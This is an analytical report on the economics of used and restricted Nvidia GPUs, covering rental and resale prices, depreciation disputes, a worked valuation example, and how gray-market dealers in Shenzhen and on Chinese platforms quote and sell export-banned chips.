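The B200 figure is weak evidence of how GPUs age. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how server makers raised prices sharply in early 2026 as memory became expensive. A year-old B200 can sell for more than its launch price if a new one now costs more still. Some of the B200s may also be unused. Barkr reports that Blackwell chips first reached the secondary market mainly through canceled orders and reassigned leases.

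All of the named publishers have something to sell. Barkr sells valuations to lenders, with a warranty backed by the insurer Munich Re. It benefits when lenders regard GPUs as good collateral, but the warranty gives it a reason not to value them too highly. Silicon Data sells price benchmarks, and Li's other company sells used GPUs. She said in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that the company and its partners refurbish and certify those GPUs, which makes it more of a dealer than its claim to neutrality suggests. Philpot is marketing director at Luxor, which publishes Hashrate Index. Dataku's author is anonymous and has no obvious product to promote.

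### Did new chips sink the old ones?

According to SemiAnalysis, the industry generally expected before late 2025 that rents for H100s and H200s would drop considerably as Blackwell chips, which are cheaper to run, arrived. In a December 2025 piece for Princeton CITP, Kshirsagar argued that each new generation of chips lowers the price of the previous one, as Tesla's price cuts on new cars did for used Teslas.

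Latent Space's *$2 H100s* recounts that H100 rental prices started at around $4.70 an hour and went above $8 during the first rush. By the end of 2025 they were near $2. But SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some owners were renewing contracts at the rate they had first signed two or three years earlier.

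SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual transactions, some of which it arranges itself. Most GPU rentals run under private contracts, so the survey is better evidence than posted hourly rates. However, SemiAnalysis sells the full data and connects AI labs with GPU owners, so it has an interest in reporting that GPUs are scarce.

Other series also show the rise but differ on its timing and size. Silicon Data's H100 rate rose from just under $2 in January 2026 to near $3 in August, according to ixbt's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), and was $2.82 on 10 October. Asianet Newsable reports on an October post by Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from Ornn, another publisher of rental prices. It says rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты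 Nvidia* (2026), also on ixbt, gives 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200, apparently from the same post. One of the articles may have confused the rise since January with the gap between actual rents and a depreciation schedule, which Asianet Newsable puts at 9% to 143%.

The ixbt article also reports that H100 rents in Ornn's data fell during the first quarter to about 23% below their January level, while SemiAnalysis saw contract prices jump in the same months. Spot and contract prices can diverge for a while. Tunguz, a venture investor who uses Ornn's data, believes spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, but in this case contract prices apparently moved first.

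The forecast was therefore wrong about rents in 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the turn to fast-growing use of AI models, and to server prices so high that some operators delayed or abandoned new data centers. If cheaper memory brings server prices down and the delayed servers arrive, the H100 will face the competition that Kshirsagar expected, only later.

Older chips have also lost value relative to newer ones, even as their rents rose. According to Tunguz, the gap between B200 and H200 rents had widened to $1.80 an hour by April 2026, which he reads as a sign of depreciation. An owner who needs cash from an H100 cares about the rent it earns, but a buyer choosing between an H100 and a B200 will look at the difference in rent.

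It is less clear how closely resale prices follow rents. Barkr argues that resale prices and rents no longer move together, because its index reached a record while H100 rents were 60% to 70% below their 2024 peak. It compares a lender who values GPUs by their rent to one who values a drilling rig by today's oil price. The comparison is fair in that a rig's value depends on oil prices over many years, but by the same reasoning, a used GPU's value still depends on the rents that buyers expect.

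Barkr's own figures fit a link between resale prices and rents better than they fit its argument that the two markets are separate. Its index bottomed out in December 2025, recovered in January and February, and made its largest jump in March. SemiAnalysis reports that rents on one-year H100 contracts passed $2 in late January and rose 15% to 20% in each of the next two months. This is only one episode, so it can't prove a link.

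### The dispute over depreciation

Cloud companies must decide how many years to spread the cost of a server over. Under straight-line depreciation, a company that buys a $30,000 GPU and expects it to last six years records a cost of $5,000 each year. Assuming a longer life lowers the annual cost and raises reported profit.

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, thinks the companies have extended these useful lives too far. He estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, Fortune (2025) reports. According to Philpot, Burry gives the chips an economic life of two to three years and has bet against Nvidia's shares. Alpine Macro, a research firm, replied that such fears are overstated, partly because new software also makes old chips faster.

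Technology companies depreciate their servers over different periods. Microsoft and Alphabet use six years. In January 2025, Meta moved to five and a half years for most of its servers, which cut its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion. That same month, Amazon shortened the life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. IntuitionLabs notes that these periods are accounting estimates for servers and network equipment in general, and don't measure when a GPU fails or no longer has buyers.

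Microsoft's Azure cloud retired its V100 machines in September 2025 after about seven and a half years of service. People who argue that GPUs have long useful lives often cite this example. It is good evidence that an old GPU can keep working, but it doesn't show how much the V100s earned in their last years, which a reseller needs to know. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* suggests that new architectures reduce a GPU's value more than wear does, so a chip in perfect condition may still be worth little.

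Silicon Data says that A100s and H100s keep far more value than a three- or five-year depreciation schedule implies. This is plainly right for the A100, since a chip from 2020 would be at zero on either schedule. For the H100, it depends on when the owner bought it. A five-year schedule leaves 20% of the price after four years but 60% after two. An H100 bought in September 2024 would therefore be on the books at 60% in September 2026, and a resale value of "more than half" could be below its book value.

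Burry's estimate of a two-to-three-year useful life looks too short for the H100 so far. Units from 2023 were past that age in October 2026 and rented for more than they had a year earlier. But the shortage may have kept them in use, and the many GPUs bought since 2024 have not yet reached that age.

### A worked example

An owner who rents out an H100 at $2.35 an hour for 80% of the year earns:

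$2.35 × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = about $16,470

The running costs are harder to estimate. WhiteFiber, a GPU cloud company, assumes $0.10 per kilowatt-hour and $1,000 a year for networking in a model based on an older chip. At that electricity price, an H100 that draws its full 700 watts all year uses about $610 of electricity. Adding networking brings the total to $1,610 a year, or 23 cents per rented hour. This is certainly too low for most owners because it omits cooling, floor space, staff and the rest of the server.

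Kshirsagar's argument implies much higher operating costs. When H100s rented for $2.10 an hour, he wrote that the rent covered operating costs plus a small margin. If the margin was 30 cents, costs were $1.80 an hour. A middle case of $1.00, roughly halfway between the two estimates, is an assumption, and owners would do better to use their own costs.

Future income is worth less than income today, so the buyer has to discount it. If N is the net income per year and r the discount rate, the value of n years of income is:

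Value = N/(1 + r) + N/(1 + r)² + … + N/(1 + r)ⁿ

SemiAnalysis reports that GPU cloud companies often earn annual returns in the teens on large long-term contracts. The table uses 15% and assumes that rents stay at $2.35 and that the GPU is worth nothing at the end.

| Cost per rented hour | Net income per year | Value with 2 years left | 3 years left | 4 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.23 | $14,860 | $24,150 | $33,920 | $42,410 |
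| $1.00 | $9,460 | $15,380 | $21,600 | $27,010 |
| $1.80 | $3,850 | $6,270 | $8,800 | $11,000 |

These values are best compared with the resale price of a working server, because a loose module can't earn rent. Philpot's range of $18,750 to $22,500 per GPU dates from the same months as the $2.35 contract. In the middle case, a buyer at those prices recovers the money, with a 15% return, in about two and a half to just over three years, which seems plausible for an H100. With costs of $1.80, the same buyer would lose money even over four years, so either Kshirsagar overestimated the costs or buyers were paying too much.

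A change in rent causes a larger percentage change in value, because the costs stay the same. Raising the rent by 20%, from $2.35 to $2.82 an hour (Silicon Data's rate for October 2026), raises the three-year value in the middle case by 35%, to about $29,100. If the rent instead starts at $2.35 and falls by 15% a year, the three-year value drops to about $16,700. Two honest valuers using these different forecasts would be more than $12,000 apart, which could explain much of the disagreement between published prices.

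A used GPU without a warranty may also fail. Philpot cites Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 148 GPU failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days. He puts the annual failure rate at about 9%, but those figures imply 6%. If every such failure were permanent, the three-year value would fall by somewhat less than a tenth.

The same method gives a much lower value for the A100. UOB Private Bank lists an 80-gigabyte A100 at $16,000, renting for $1.62 an hour, and calculates that the rent would cover the price in 16.9 months at 80% use. That calculation excludes power, cooling, the server and the cost of borrowing. With costs of $1.00 an hour, the A100 nets about $4,340 a year. That makes it worth about $7,060 with two years left and $9,920 with three, close to Compute Exchange's range of $7,000 to $9,500. The A100 first went on sale in 2020, and a buyer who paid $16,000 would need nearly six more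 years of steady rent to justify that price.

The rents in these examples predate the November US rule that restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in data centers abroad. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a reposted article from 2 December, quotes a Goldman Sachs specialist who saw unusually many GPUs from working data centers come up for sale after the rule. He mentions mainly B300s and expects the glut to be temporary. The claim needs confirmation, but if it is right, cheap B300s would also lower what buyers will pay for an H100. A seller in December 2026 should ask for new quotes, because even October's may be too high.

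## How Nvidia chips are bought and sold in Shenzhen and online in China

Shenzhen is the best-known place in China to buy restricted Nvidia chips, and most of what outsiders know about the trade comes from reporters who went there and asked for prices. Vendors offered them single A100 cards in 2023 and whole B300 servers in 2026. Most of these goods were new or of unstated condition, so the reporting is better evidence of how dealers work than of what happens to used chips. Only a few reports, from 2025 and 2026, deal with used A100s and H100s.

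The dealers cluster in Huaqiangbei, a subdistrict of Shenzhen that is home to the world's biggest electronics wholesale market, according to *Tech war* (Pan and Deng). *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* (Swanson and Fu) describes a maze of stalls there half a mile long. The sales are legal in China, but vendors have generally tried to avoid the attention of both US and Chinese authorities.

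### From single cards to $3 million servers

In June 2023, Reuters visited SEG Plaza, a skyscraper in Huaqiangbei whose first ten floors are full of electronics shops. The shops did not advertise A100s, but when reporters asked discreetly, two vendors offered small numbers at $20,000 each, about double the usual price. *Inside China’s underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023), the Reuters report as published by Inquirer Business, draws on ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China. All ten said small numbers of A100s were easy to get, but only one could supply H100s.

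The vendors said their usual customers were app developers, startups, researchers and gamers, and one also sold to local authorities. Pantheon Lab, a Hong Kong startup, wanted two to four new A100 cards and had quotes of about $19,150 each. The economics department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong had already bought four. That purchase is stronger evidence than the quotes because a named lecturer there confirmed it.

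Other reporters heard similar prices in 2023. A Huaqiangbei vendor asked Pan and Deng for 128,000 yuan (about $17,700) per A100. A seller in Shanghai asked for 125,000 yuan for an A100 and 108,000 for an A800, according to The Straits Times' *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban*. The A100 therefore cost only 16% more than the A800, which Nvidia could still legally export to China at the time. The A800's slower links between chips matter little to someone buying two or three cards.

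By 2024 reporters were hearing about much larger orders. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July and contacted 25 of them, according to Epoch AI. Many handled dozens of chips a month. Some offered eight-GPU servers for around $300,000, and buyers could usually get their goods within weeks, according to the news site Semafor. Semafor judged the quantities too small for a tech giant but large enough for a startup or a small research institute.

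The New York Times visited the following month and spoke to 11 vendors. One said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another claimed to have shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, for $103 million. He showed the reporters photos and a message in which he and his supplier arranged the delivery.

Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* reports that an electrical appliance company in eastern China ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. According to Epoch AI, the order was big enough that Nvidia staff inspected the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. The servers were almost certainly new, because Nvidia would have had little reason to inspect secondhand ones.

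In July 2025 the Financial Times found that the B200 had become the most sought-after model. Some sellers compared its availability to a seafood market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. One company, Gate of the Era, had estimated sales of almost $400 million, which would buy roughly 800 to 950 eight-GPU servers with new chips at the going rate of $420,000 to $490,000 each.

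Reporters from the video outlet Gamers Nexus spent three weeks in Shenzhen, Hong Kong and four other cities, where they met suppliers, middlemen, users and repairers. They also bought a GPU smuggled into China, according to the outlet's entry for the Online Journalism Awards. The purchase confirms that buyers can get smuggled GPUs, but it doesn't show how many are sold.

By November 2026, vendors in Huaqiangbei were quoting prices for servers with eight B300s. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that Joshua Yang of The Washington Post found them for sale there shortly after the US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips. One vendor asked for 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. Prices at other stalls reached $3.4 million, and Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*,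 concludes that finding such a server takes little more than asking the right person.

### How many sellers there are

Published counts of sellers range from about 40 to thousands, mostly because they cover different things. In 2023, Reuters found about 40 sellers of A100s on one electronics procurement website, most of them in Huaqiangbei. The Journal counted 70 distributors on online marketplaces. According to Epoch AI, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips, but The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* gives the newspaper's finding as "dozens of suppliers". Pan and Deng mention thousands of unofficial intermediaries, which probably includes anyone who knows a supplier and can introduce a customer.

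Adding these numbers together could count the same shop two or three times, since a shop in Huaqiangbei may also advertise online. The numbers also don't show that the trade grew between 2023 and 2024, because each outlet looked in a different place.

The Journal was also in touch with only about a third of the distributors it counted, and the Times spoke to roughly one in nine of the stores it counted. The remaining sellers claimed to have chips, but nobody seems to have asked them for details. Epoch AI notes that fewer reports gave a count for 2025, so it is unclear whether the number of sellers has since risen or fallen.

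### From inquiry to delivery

A buyer in Huaqiangbei tells a vendor which model he wants and how many, but the vendor may well have none in stock. The vendor who quoted The Washington Post 20 million yuan for a B300 server called his suppliers first. He was in effect working as a broker, since keeping even ten servers in stock at that price would have required $30 million.

The quote is valid only until the supplier changes its price. A vendor named Wu told the Post that a B300 server had cost $2 million two months earlier. When prices rise that fast, a supplier gains by waiting to sell, and a buyer who takes a week to decide may have to start again. Dealers who hold stock profit from the increase, but middlemen need people to keep buying. Wu thought that beyond a certain price demand would become very low, which would be bad for business.

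Vendors keep the goods in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and show them to buyers only after a prepayment, according to an account of the Post's visit in The Insider's *WP*. An honest vendor with millions of dollars' worth of servers might require this to deter thieves and to keep out reporters, investigators and people who are only curious. A fraudster with an empty warehouse would also ask for a prepayment, so the demand doesn't show whether the vendor has the servers.

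A buyer can limit the risk by using escrow or by keeping the prepayment small and refundable. The buyer could probably also sue, since the sale is legal in China. But a lawsuit would put the purchase on public record, and a company that worries about US sanctions may prefer to lose its deposit.

Goods in a Shenzhen warehouse are ready for collection, while goods in Hong Kong still have to pass Chinese customs. US export controls cover Hong Kong as well, so shipping a restricted chip to a warehouse there without a license violates them even if the chip never reaches the mainland.

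In 2024, one vendor promised The New York Times delivery in two weeks. By December 2026, two resellers were telling the South China Morning Post that B300 servers took several weeks or longer to deliver, according to Freedom Bunker. A long wait suggests that the seller still has to find the server, possibly abroad.

The vendors who quoted prices to Pantheon Lab told it that the cards came without warranty or support. A seller in Guangdong told The Straits Times that the A100 no longer had authorized agents, so any guarantee would have to come from the seller. Nvidia confirmed in 2026 that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

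Some vendors have used the lack of support to promote other products. When The Straits Times asked about A100s in Huaqiangbei, vendors quickly recommended Chinese-made chips as safer, while admitting that they were less powerful. The lack of support has also become more costly as hardware prices have risen. A dead A100 cost its owner about $20,000 in 2023. At $3 million for a server with eight B300s, one dead B300 is a loss of about $375,000.

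Large technology companies have another reason to avoid the stalls. Sources told Reuters in April 2026 that many of them avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of US sanctions. They can instead rent it from a smaller company that owns the servers. That company may be the one buying chips in Huaqiangbei, so the buyer at a stall isn't necessarily the user.

### Advertisements on Taobao, Xiaohongshu and Douyin

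From the beginning, sellers were more open online than in SEG Plaza. In June 2023, Reuters found A100s listed on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace; Xiaohongshu, a social network similar to Instagram; and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The Straits Times found many listings for high-end GPUs on Xiaohongshu and the shopping sites Pinduoduo and JD, often at inflated prices and with doubtful warranties.

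Alibaba, Xiaohongshu and Douyin's owner, ByteDance, did not respond when Reuters asked them about the listings in 2023. Two years later, sellers on Douyin and Xiaohongshu were advertising everything from gaming cards to complete B200 servers, Tom's Hardware reports.

A listing is mainly useful to an investigator as a lead, because it gives a seller's account, an asking price and sometimes a location. Xiaohongshu and similar sites show the region of a user's internet address, which allowed The Straits Times to place one seller in Shanghai. PC Gamer reports that the Financial Times obtained packaging and installation photos with the logos of Supermicro, Dell and Asus, though nothing suggested that these companies knew about the advertisements or the sales. A legible serial number would be much more useful than a logo, which identifies only a server's manufacturer.

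Some sellers advertised chips they could not yet have had. Distributors were promoting the B300 in July 2025, but Nvidia and its partners only began shipping it that September. These sellers were taking orders in advance, presumably hoping to find a supplier later. Two years earlier, Pan and Deng found several vendors offering Nvidia GPUs on Douyin, but it was difficult to verify whether they had access to A100s or H100s.

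### Why an offer may not mean a chip

Supply can look larger than it is when several vendors offer the same servers. Suppose a supplier in Hong Kong tells five vendors in Huaqiangbei that he has ten B300 servers, and each vendor offers all ten to customers and advertises them on Xiaohongshu. A reporter who visits all five stalls will hear of fifty servers. Demand can also look too large when one customer asks several vendors, and a supplier who hears from all of them may raise his price. Brokers' lists outside China have the same problem, but buyers there can more easily ask for an inventory with serial numbers.

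The Washington Post's reporters could not verify that the B300 servers on offer existed, but they did see RTX 5090 gaming cards and RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*. Their visit is therefore firm evidence only for the cards. The absence of servers is not suspicious in itself, because a vendor can keep cards on a shelf, but an eight-GPU server is too heavy and expensive for a stall.

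But a week later, a Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" through his channels, for both purchase and rent. Either the Post's vendors had better suppliers, or some of them were quoting prices for servers they would have struggled to deliver. The latter is quite possible, since a vendor who calls around for a price has not yet reserved anything. The reseller also had a reason to steer customers toward the older models he was selling.

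Buyers may receive a different chip from the one they ordered. In 2023 some vendors warned Reuters that fraud had become common, with refurbished chips being sold as A100s. A buyer can catch a crude fake by running the card and comparing its speed and memory with Nvidia's data sheet, but a genuine used A100 that a workshop has cleaned and resold as new would pass that test. It would have fewer years of use left than a new card, and no manufacturer's warranty that might reveal it was used.

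Government procurement records are firmer evidence than offers because they name a buyer and a supplier. Citing tender documents, *China acquires Nvidia chips despite US ban* (TechCentral, 2024) reports that Chinese military bodies, state-run AI institutes and universities bought small batches of banned Nvidia chips from largely unknown suppliers in the year to January 2024. Thubron's *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips* reports that tenders from November 2023 to February 2024 show small resellers supplying the chips in servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte.

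Tenders rarely give the date of import, and a server that a reseller delivered in the winter of 2023 could have entered China before the rules covered it. Private companies don't publish tenders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and counted only the chips they explicitly mention, so it regards its findings as an underestimate. Counts of offers are more likely to be too high, at least where vendors share suppliers.

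The message about the $103 million shipment is better evidence than an offer because it named a delivery month and a sum. It is weaker evidence than a tender because a photo can show someone else's servers, and a vendor may exaggerate to impress a customer or a reporter. Swanson and Fu, working with C4ADS, also found that more than a dozen state-affiliated entities had bought restricted chips, so there were real customers for such goods.

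### What happens to used A100s and H100s in China

In 2025 Chinese regulators raised data-security concerns about the H20 and effectively banned its purchase. Companies then turned to used A100s and H100s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes reported that companies were stripping down the older hardware and rebuilding it into cheap systems for inference. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' questions.

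An old chip can do this work well because inference depends heavily on memory. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a GPU has to read the model's parameters from its memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits on an 80-gigabyte A100. That chip reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so one pass takes:

70 / 2,000 = 0.035 seconds

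The A100 can therefore generate a single answer at up to about 28 tokens a second, faster than most people read. In practice it would serve many users at once, because one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them.

Tom's Hardware goes further, arguing that even a repurposed A100 was more attractive to Chinese buyers than a new H20. Its reasoning is only half convincing. The A100 does about twice as many calculations a second as the H20, which helps with training and reading long prompts. But the H20 has more memory and about twice the memory bandwidth, so it should generate answers faster. The A100's main advantage in late 2025 was probably that companies could buy it without defying their own regulator.

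The report gives no number for chips rebuilt this way, names no company, and mentions that reliability was declining. Two other reports make the rebuilds more plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* reports that around a dozen small firms in Shenzhen repair data-center GPUs, mostly A100s and H100s, and that one handles up to 500 a month. There must therefore be a considerable installed stock. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that in 2026 companies were paying as much as 600,000 yuan for a server built around the five-year-old A100.

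Rebuilt systems probably go to small buyers. In a comment under the article on used GPUs, which cites the Gamers Nexus documentary, an anonymous reader claims that schools and hobbyists use these systems and that big technology companies want large quantities and proper support. This is weak evidence, but it fits what vendors told Reuters about their customers in 2023.

Rebuilding also makes chips harder to trace. A workshop might combine five working modules from one broken server with three from another on a single board. The serial number on the server's case would then lead to the case's first owner, who may never have owned some of the GPUs. Some of the GPUs may have been imported legally and others smuggled, so anyone tracing them has to check each module separately.

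Older models became more important to resellers again at the end of 2026. The Shenzhen reseller who had no B300s told the South China Morning Post that the H200, H100 and A100 were the best options left. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that buyers who wanted immediate delivery had to settle for these chips. Both this article and Freedom Bunker relay the South China Morning Post's reporting, so neither independently confirms the claim, which rests on what one reseller could get.

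His remark doesn't establish that the chips were used. The A100s probably were, given their age, although a few may have sat unused for years. An H100 could be new or used. An H200 might well be new and might even have a US license, though Washington's conditions had made approval difficult, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). A buyer who takes one of these chips as a substitute for a B300 should ask how long it has run and in whose data center, though a Huaqiangbei vendor who found it by phone probably won't know.

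## Reading Chinese prices as a sign of supply

A server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan in China at the end of 2025 and about 22 million a year later. Nobody publishes a count of the restricted chips that enter China, and the price is a poor substitute for one. It rises when fewer chips get through, but also when servers become more expensive everywhere, when Chinese companies need more computing power, or when Chinese customs officers turn chips away.

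The B300 servers are new or nearly new, and the A100 servers are almost certainly used. Quotes for H100s and H200s rarely include the chips' condition, so those could be new or used.

### Prices since late 2025

Press reports convert yuan into dollars at different rates, sometimes within one article. In *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, Thubron gives $589,000 for 4 million yuan and $1.1 million for 8 million, which implies rates of 6.8 and 7.3 yuan to the dollar. On those figures, a server price that doubled in yuan rose only 87% in dollars.

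The table therefore converts every price at 6.8. The June prices come from a Financial Times survey of Chinese chip traders, reported in udn's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求 輝達AI晶片黑市價翻倍*.

| Date | Eight-GPU server | Price in yuan | Price in dollars | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | B300 | About 4 million | $590,000 | Reuters, in The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 | About 7 million | $1.03 million | Reuters, in The Standard |
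| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million | $1.18 million | Financial Times, in udn |
| December 2026 | B300 | About 22 million | $3.24 million | South China Morning Post, in Freedom Bunker |
| Late 2025 | A100 | About 200,000 | $29,000 | Financial Times, in udn |
| June 2026 | A100 | About 600,000 | $88,000 | Financial Times, in udn |

The B300's price rose fastest between June and early November. One Huaqiangbei vendor remembered a price of $2 million in late September. By 9 November it had reached $2.8 million (about 19 million yuan), according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

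These figures come from dealers, and each news organization asked different ones. The Financial Times also gave a price for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand server, while the others refer to B300 servers in general. Differences between dealers could easily explain the step from 7 million to 8 million yuan, but the rise from 4 million to 22 million is far too large to explain that way.

### What a Chinese buyer pays for

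The Chinese price of a smuggled server has four parts:

Price in China = price abroad + transport and tax + payment for risk + middlemen's margin

Even outside China, published prices for a B300 server differ by a factor of three. The Financial Times gave about $400,000 in June. Reuters' sources put the price at $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 in April. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimated $500,000 to $600,000 in November, according to The Insider. The South China Morning Post found third-party listings at $770,000 to $1.2 million.

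The choice of US price largely determines the China premium, the Chinese price divided by the US one. If a server costs $3 million in China, the most expensive US listing gives a premium of 2.5:

3 / 1.2 = 2.5

Reuters' US price gives more than twice as much:

3 / 0.55 = 5.5

Ferreira reports a markup of five to six times and Freedom Bunker reports one of 2.5 to 4 times. They start from almost the same Chinese price, so the difference comes mainly from the prices they compare it with. The exchange rate matters less. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, 22 million yuan is $3.24 million, and the markups become 5.9 and 2.7 times.

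Each US price may be right for a different kind of buyer. A large customer that can wait probably pays about $550,000. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites a China Times report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks, so a broker who needs a server this month has to buy from someone who already has one, and may well pay the listing price.

An analyst has to use the same measure of US prices throughout. With Reuters' US prices, the premium was about 1.2 in late 2025, 1.9 in April and, if the US price had not changed since April, 5.9 in December. Comparing April's 1.9 with the 2.7 from the December listings would miss most of that increase. But if US prices really had doubled by December, much of the increase since April would reflect a worldwide rise in prices.

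Air freight for a server of this kind, which weighs well over 100 kilograms, probably costs only a few thousand dollars. Tax is a larger cost, since China's standard value-added tax on goods is 13%. According to DIGITIMES, importing the chips is legal on the Chinese side if they clear customs and the taxes are paid. If the 22 million yuan includes the value-added tax, about 2.5 million yuan (22 × 13/113) goes to the state. It is unclear from the press reports whether their B300 prices include it.

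| Part of the December price | If the server cost $550,000 abroad | If it cost $1.2 million abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Price abroad | $550,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Value-added tax, if included | $370,000 | $370,000 |
| Freight | A few thousand dollars | A few thousand dollars |
| Left for risk and middlemen | About $2.3 million | About $1.7 million |

The risk of losing goods can explain only part of the last row. Suppose authorities seize a fraction p of the servers on their way to China. A smuggler who breaks even has to charge, for each server that arrives:

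Cost / (1 − p)

If a server costs $550,000 and one in five is lost, the losses add about $137,000 to the cost of each server that arrives. Authorities would have to seize about 81% of servers for seizures alone to explain the December price before tax, or 58% if each server cost $1.2 million. No report suggests losses on that scale.

Smugglers also charge for the risk of prison, and that premium is hard to estimate. The risk probably looked larger after March 2026, when US prosecutors brought charges in the Supermicro case. One trader told the Financial Times that the loophole had narrowed and that higher prices made the trade riskier for middlemen. A middleman who buys a server before finding a customer risks several times as much money as he did a year earlier.

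Published prices aren't enough to separate the middlemen's margin from the payment for risk. When servers are scarce, the price depends on what the most eager buyers will pay, and whoever already holds stock keeps the difference. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports an anonymous trader's claim that people in the business had made about $15 million a month from B300s and other chips. At December's prices, that would take only about seven to nine B300 servers a month, so the claim is possible, though it could be a boast.

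The margin was much smaller in 2025. Tom's Hardware calculates that sellers could make over $100,000 on each B200 server that July, when the servers sold in China for 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% above US prices. The late-2025 quote for a B300 server was 4 million yuan. If that included tax and the server cost $500,000 abroad, only about $20,000 was left for everyone involved, which is hardly enough to pay for smuggling. Either the quote excluded tax or dealers were buying for less than $500,000.

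### Smaller premiums on older chips

An A100 server in China cost 600,000 yuan, or about $88,000, in June 2026. That October, Core 4 was asking $49,750 per server for its used cluster. The Chinese price was 1.8 times the American one, or 1.6 times after removing 13% tax.

Even this small premium may be an overestimate. Core 4's A100s had 40 gigabytes of memory, while the Financial Times' traders apparently didn't specify the version. At Compute Exchange's prices, eight 80-gigabyte A100s cost $56,000 to $76,000 without the rest of the server. If the Chinese servers had the larger memory, there may have been almost no premium. In late 2025, an A100 server in China cost 200,000 yuan, or about $3,700 per GPU, which is within the range that US eBay buyers reportedly paid for a single used card.

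The premium is probably low because so many A100s entered China legally before October 2022. The low premium makes used A100s unattractive to smugglers. Someone who bought a server at Core 4's price and sold it in Shenzhen would have at most about $28,000 left after tax to cover freight, risk and middlemen. A B300 server is similar to ship and left at least $1.7 million in December. This gap is one reason to expect smugglers to prefer new chips, though those who can't get B300s might settle for a smaller margin.

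The H200 shows how much a missing detail about tax can matter. Shanghai Metals Market, or SMM, a publisher of metal prices that also collects quotes for AI hardware, recorded two prices for a single H200 on 15 September 2026. The card cost 420,000 yuan with tax in Shenzhen and $53,500 in Hong Kong. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the Hong Kong price is about 363,800 yuan, so the Shenzhen card looks 15% more expensive. Removing the tax changes the comparison:

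420,000 / 1.13 = about 371,700 yuan

The difference falls to about 2%, or 7,900 yuan, and disappears at an exchange rate of 7 yuan to the dollar. Other quotes collected that day support a tax adjustment of about this size. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, cost up to 47,800 yuan with tax and 42,600 without, a difference of 12%. A buyer was looking for H200 cards at 410,000 yuan, so 420,000 was close to what someone would pay.

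Hong Kong is a poor stand-in for the United States, however. US export controls cover the city too, so $53,500 may already include the cost of getting around them. The comparison only measures the cost of moving cards from Hong Kong to Shenzhen. That was surprisingly cheap, given that traders had told the Financial Times in June that it was very risky. Perhaps customs controls had eased by September, or the cards on sale in Shenzhen had crossed the border earlier.

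### Less supply or more demand

Server prices in China rise when fewer servers reach the country or when Chinese companies want more of them. A drop in supply reduces the number sold, while higher demand increases it because dealers find it worthwhile to bring more in. Sales counts would therefore show which had happened, but gray-market dealers don't publish them. The next best option is a second measurement that responds differently to the two causes.

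#### Rents

Comparing rental prices for GPU servers in China and the United States removes the effect of worldwide demand, which should raise prices in both countries. In 2024, Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, which cites a Financial Times report. udn attributes the low Chinese prices at that time to the large number of smuggled chips.

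By June 2026 the gap had closed. The Financial Times compared the main rental platforms in both countries and found similar prices, with some of the newest Blackwell chips costing more in China. American rents had risen strongly that year, so Chinese rents must have risen even faster. This suggests a cause within China, which could be either tighter supply or stronger demand.

Supply and demand both changed in the spring of 2026. Reuters' sources blamed the scarcity on tighter US enforcement after the Supermicro prosecution, but they also described strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of worldwide token use grew from 5% in March 2025 to 32% a year later. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that token use had grown as much as six- or sevenfold since December, according to The Standard. B300 prices would probably have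 risen from that growth even without the prosecution.

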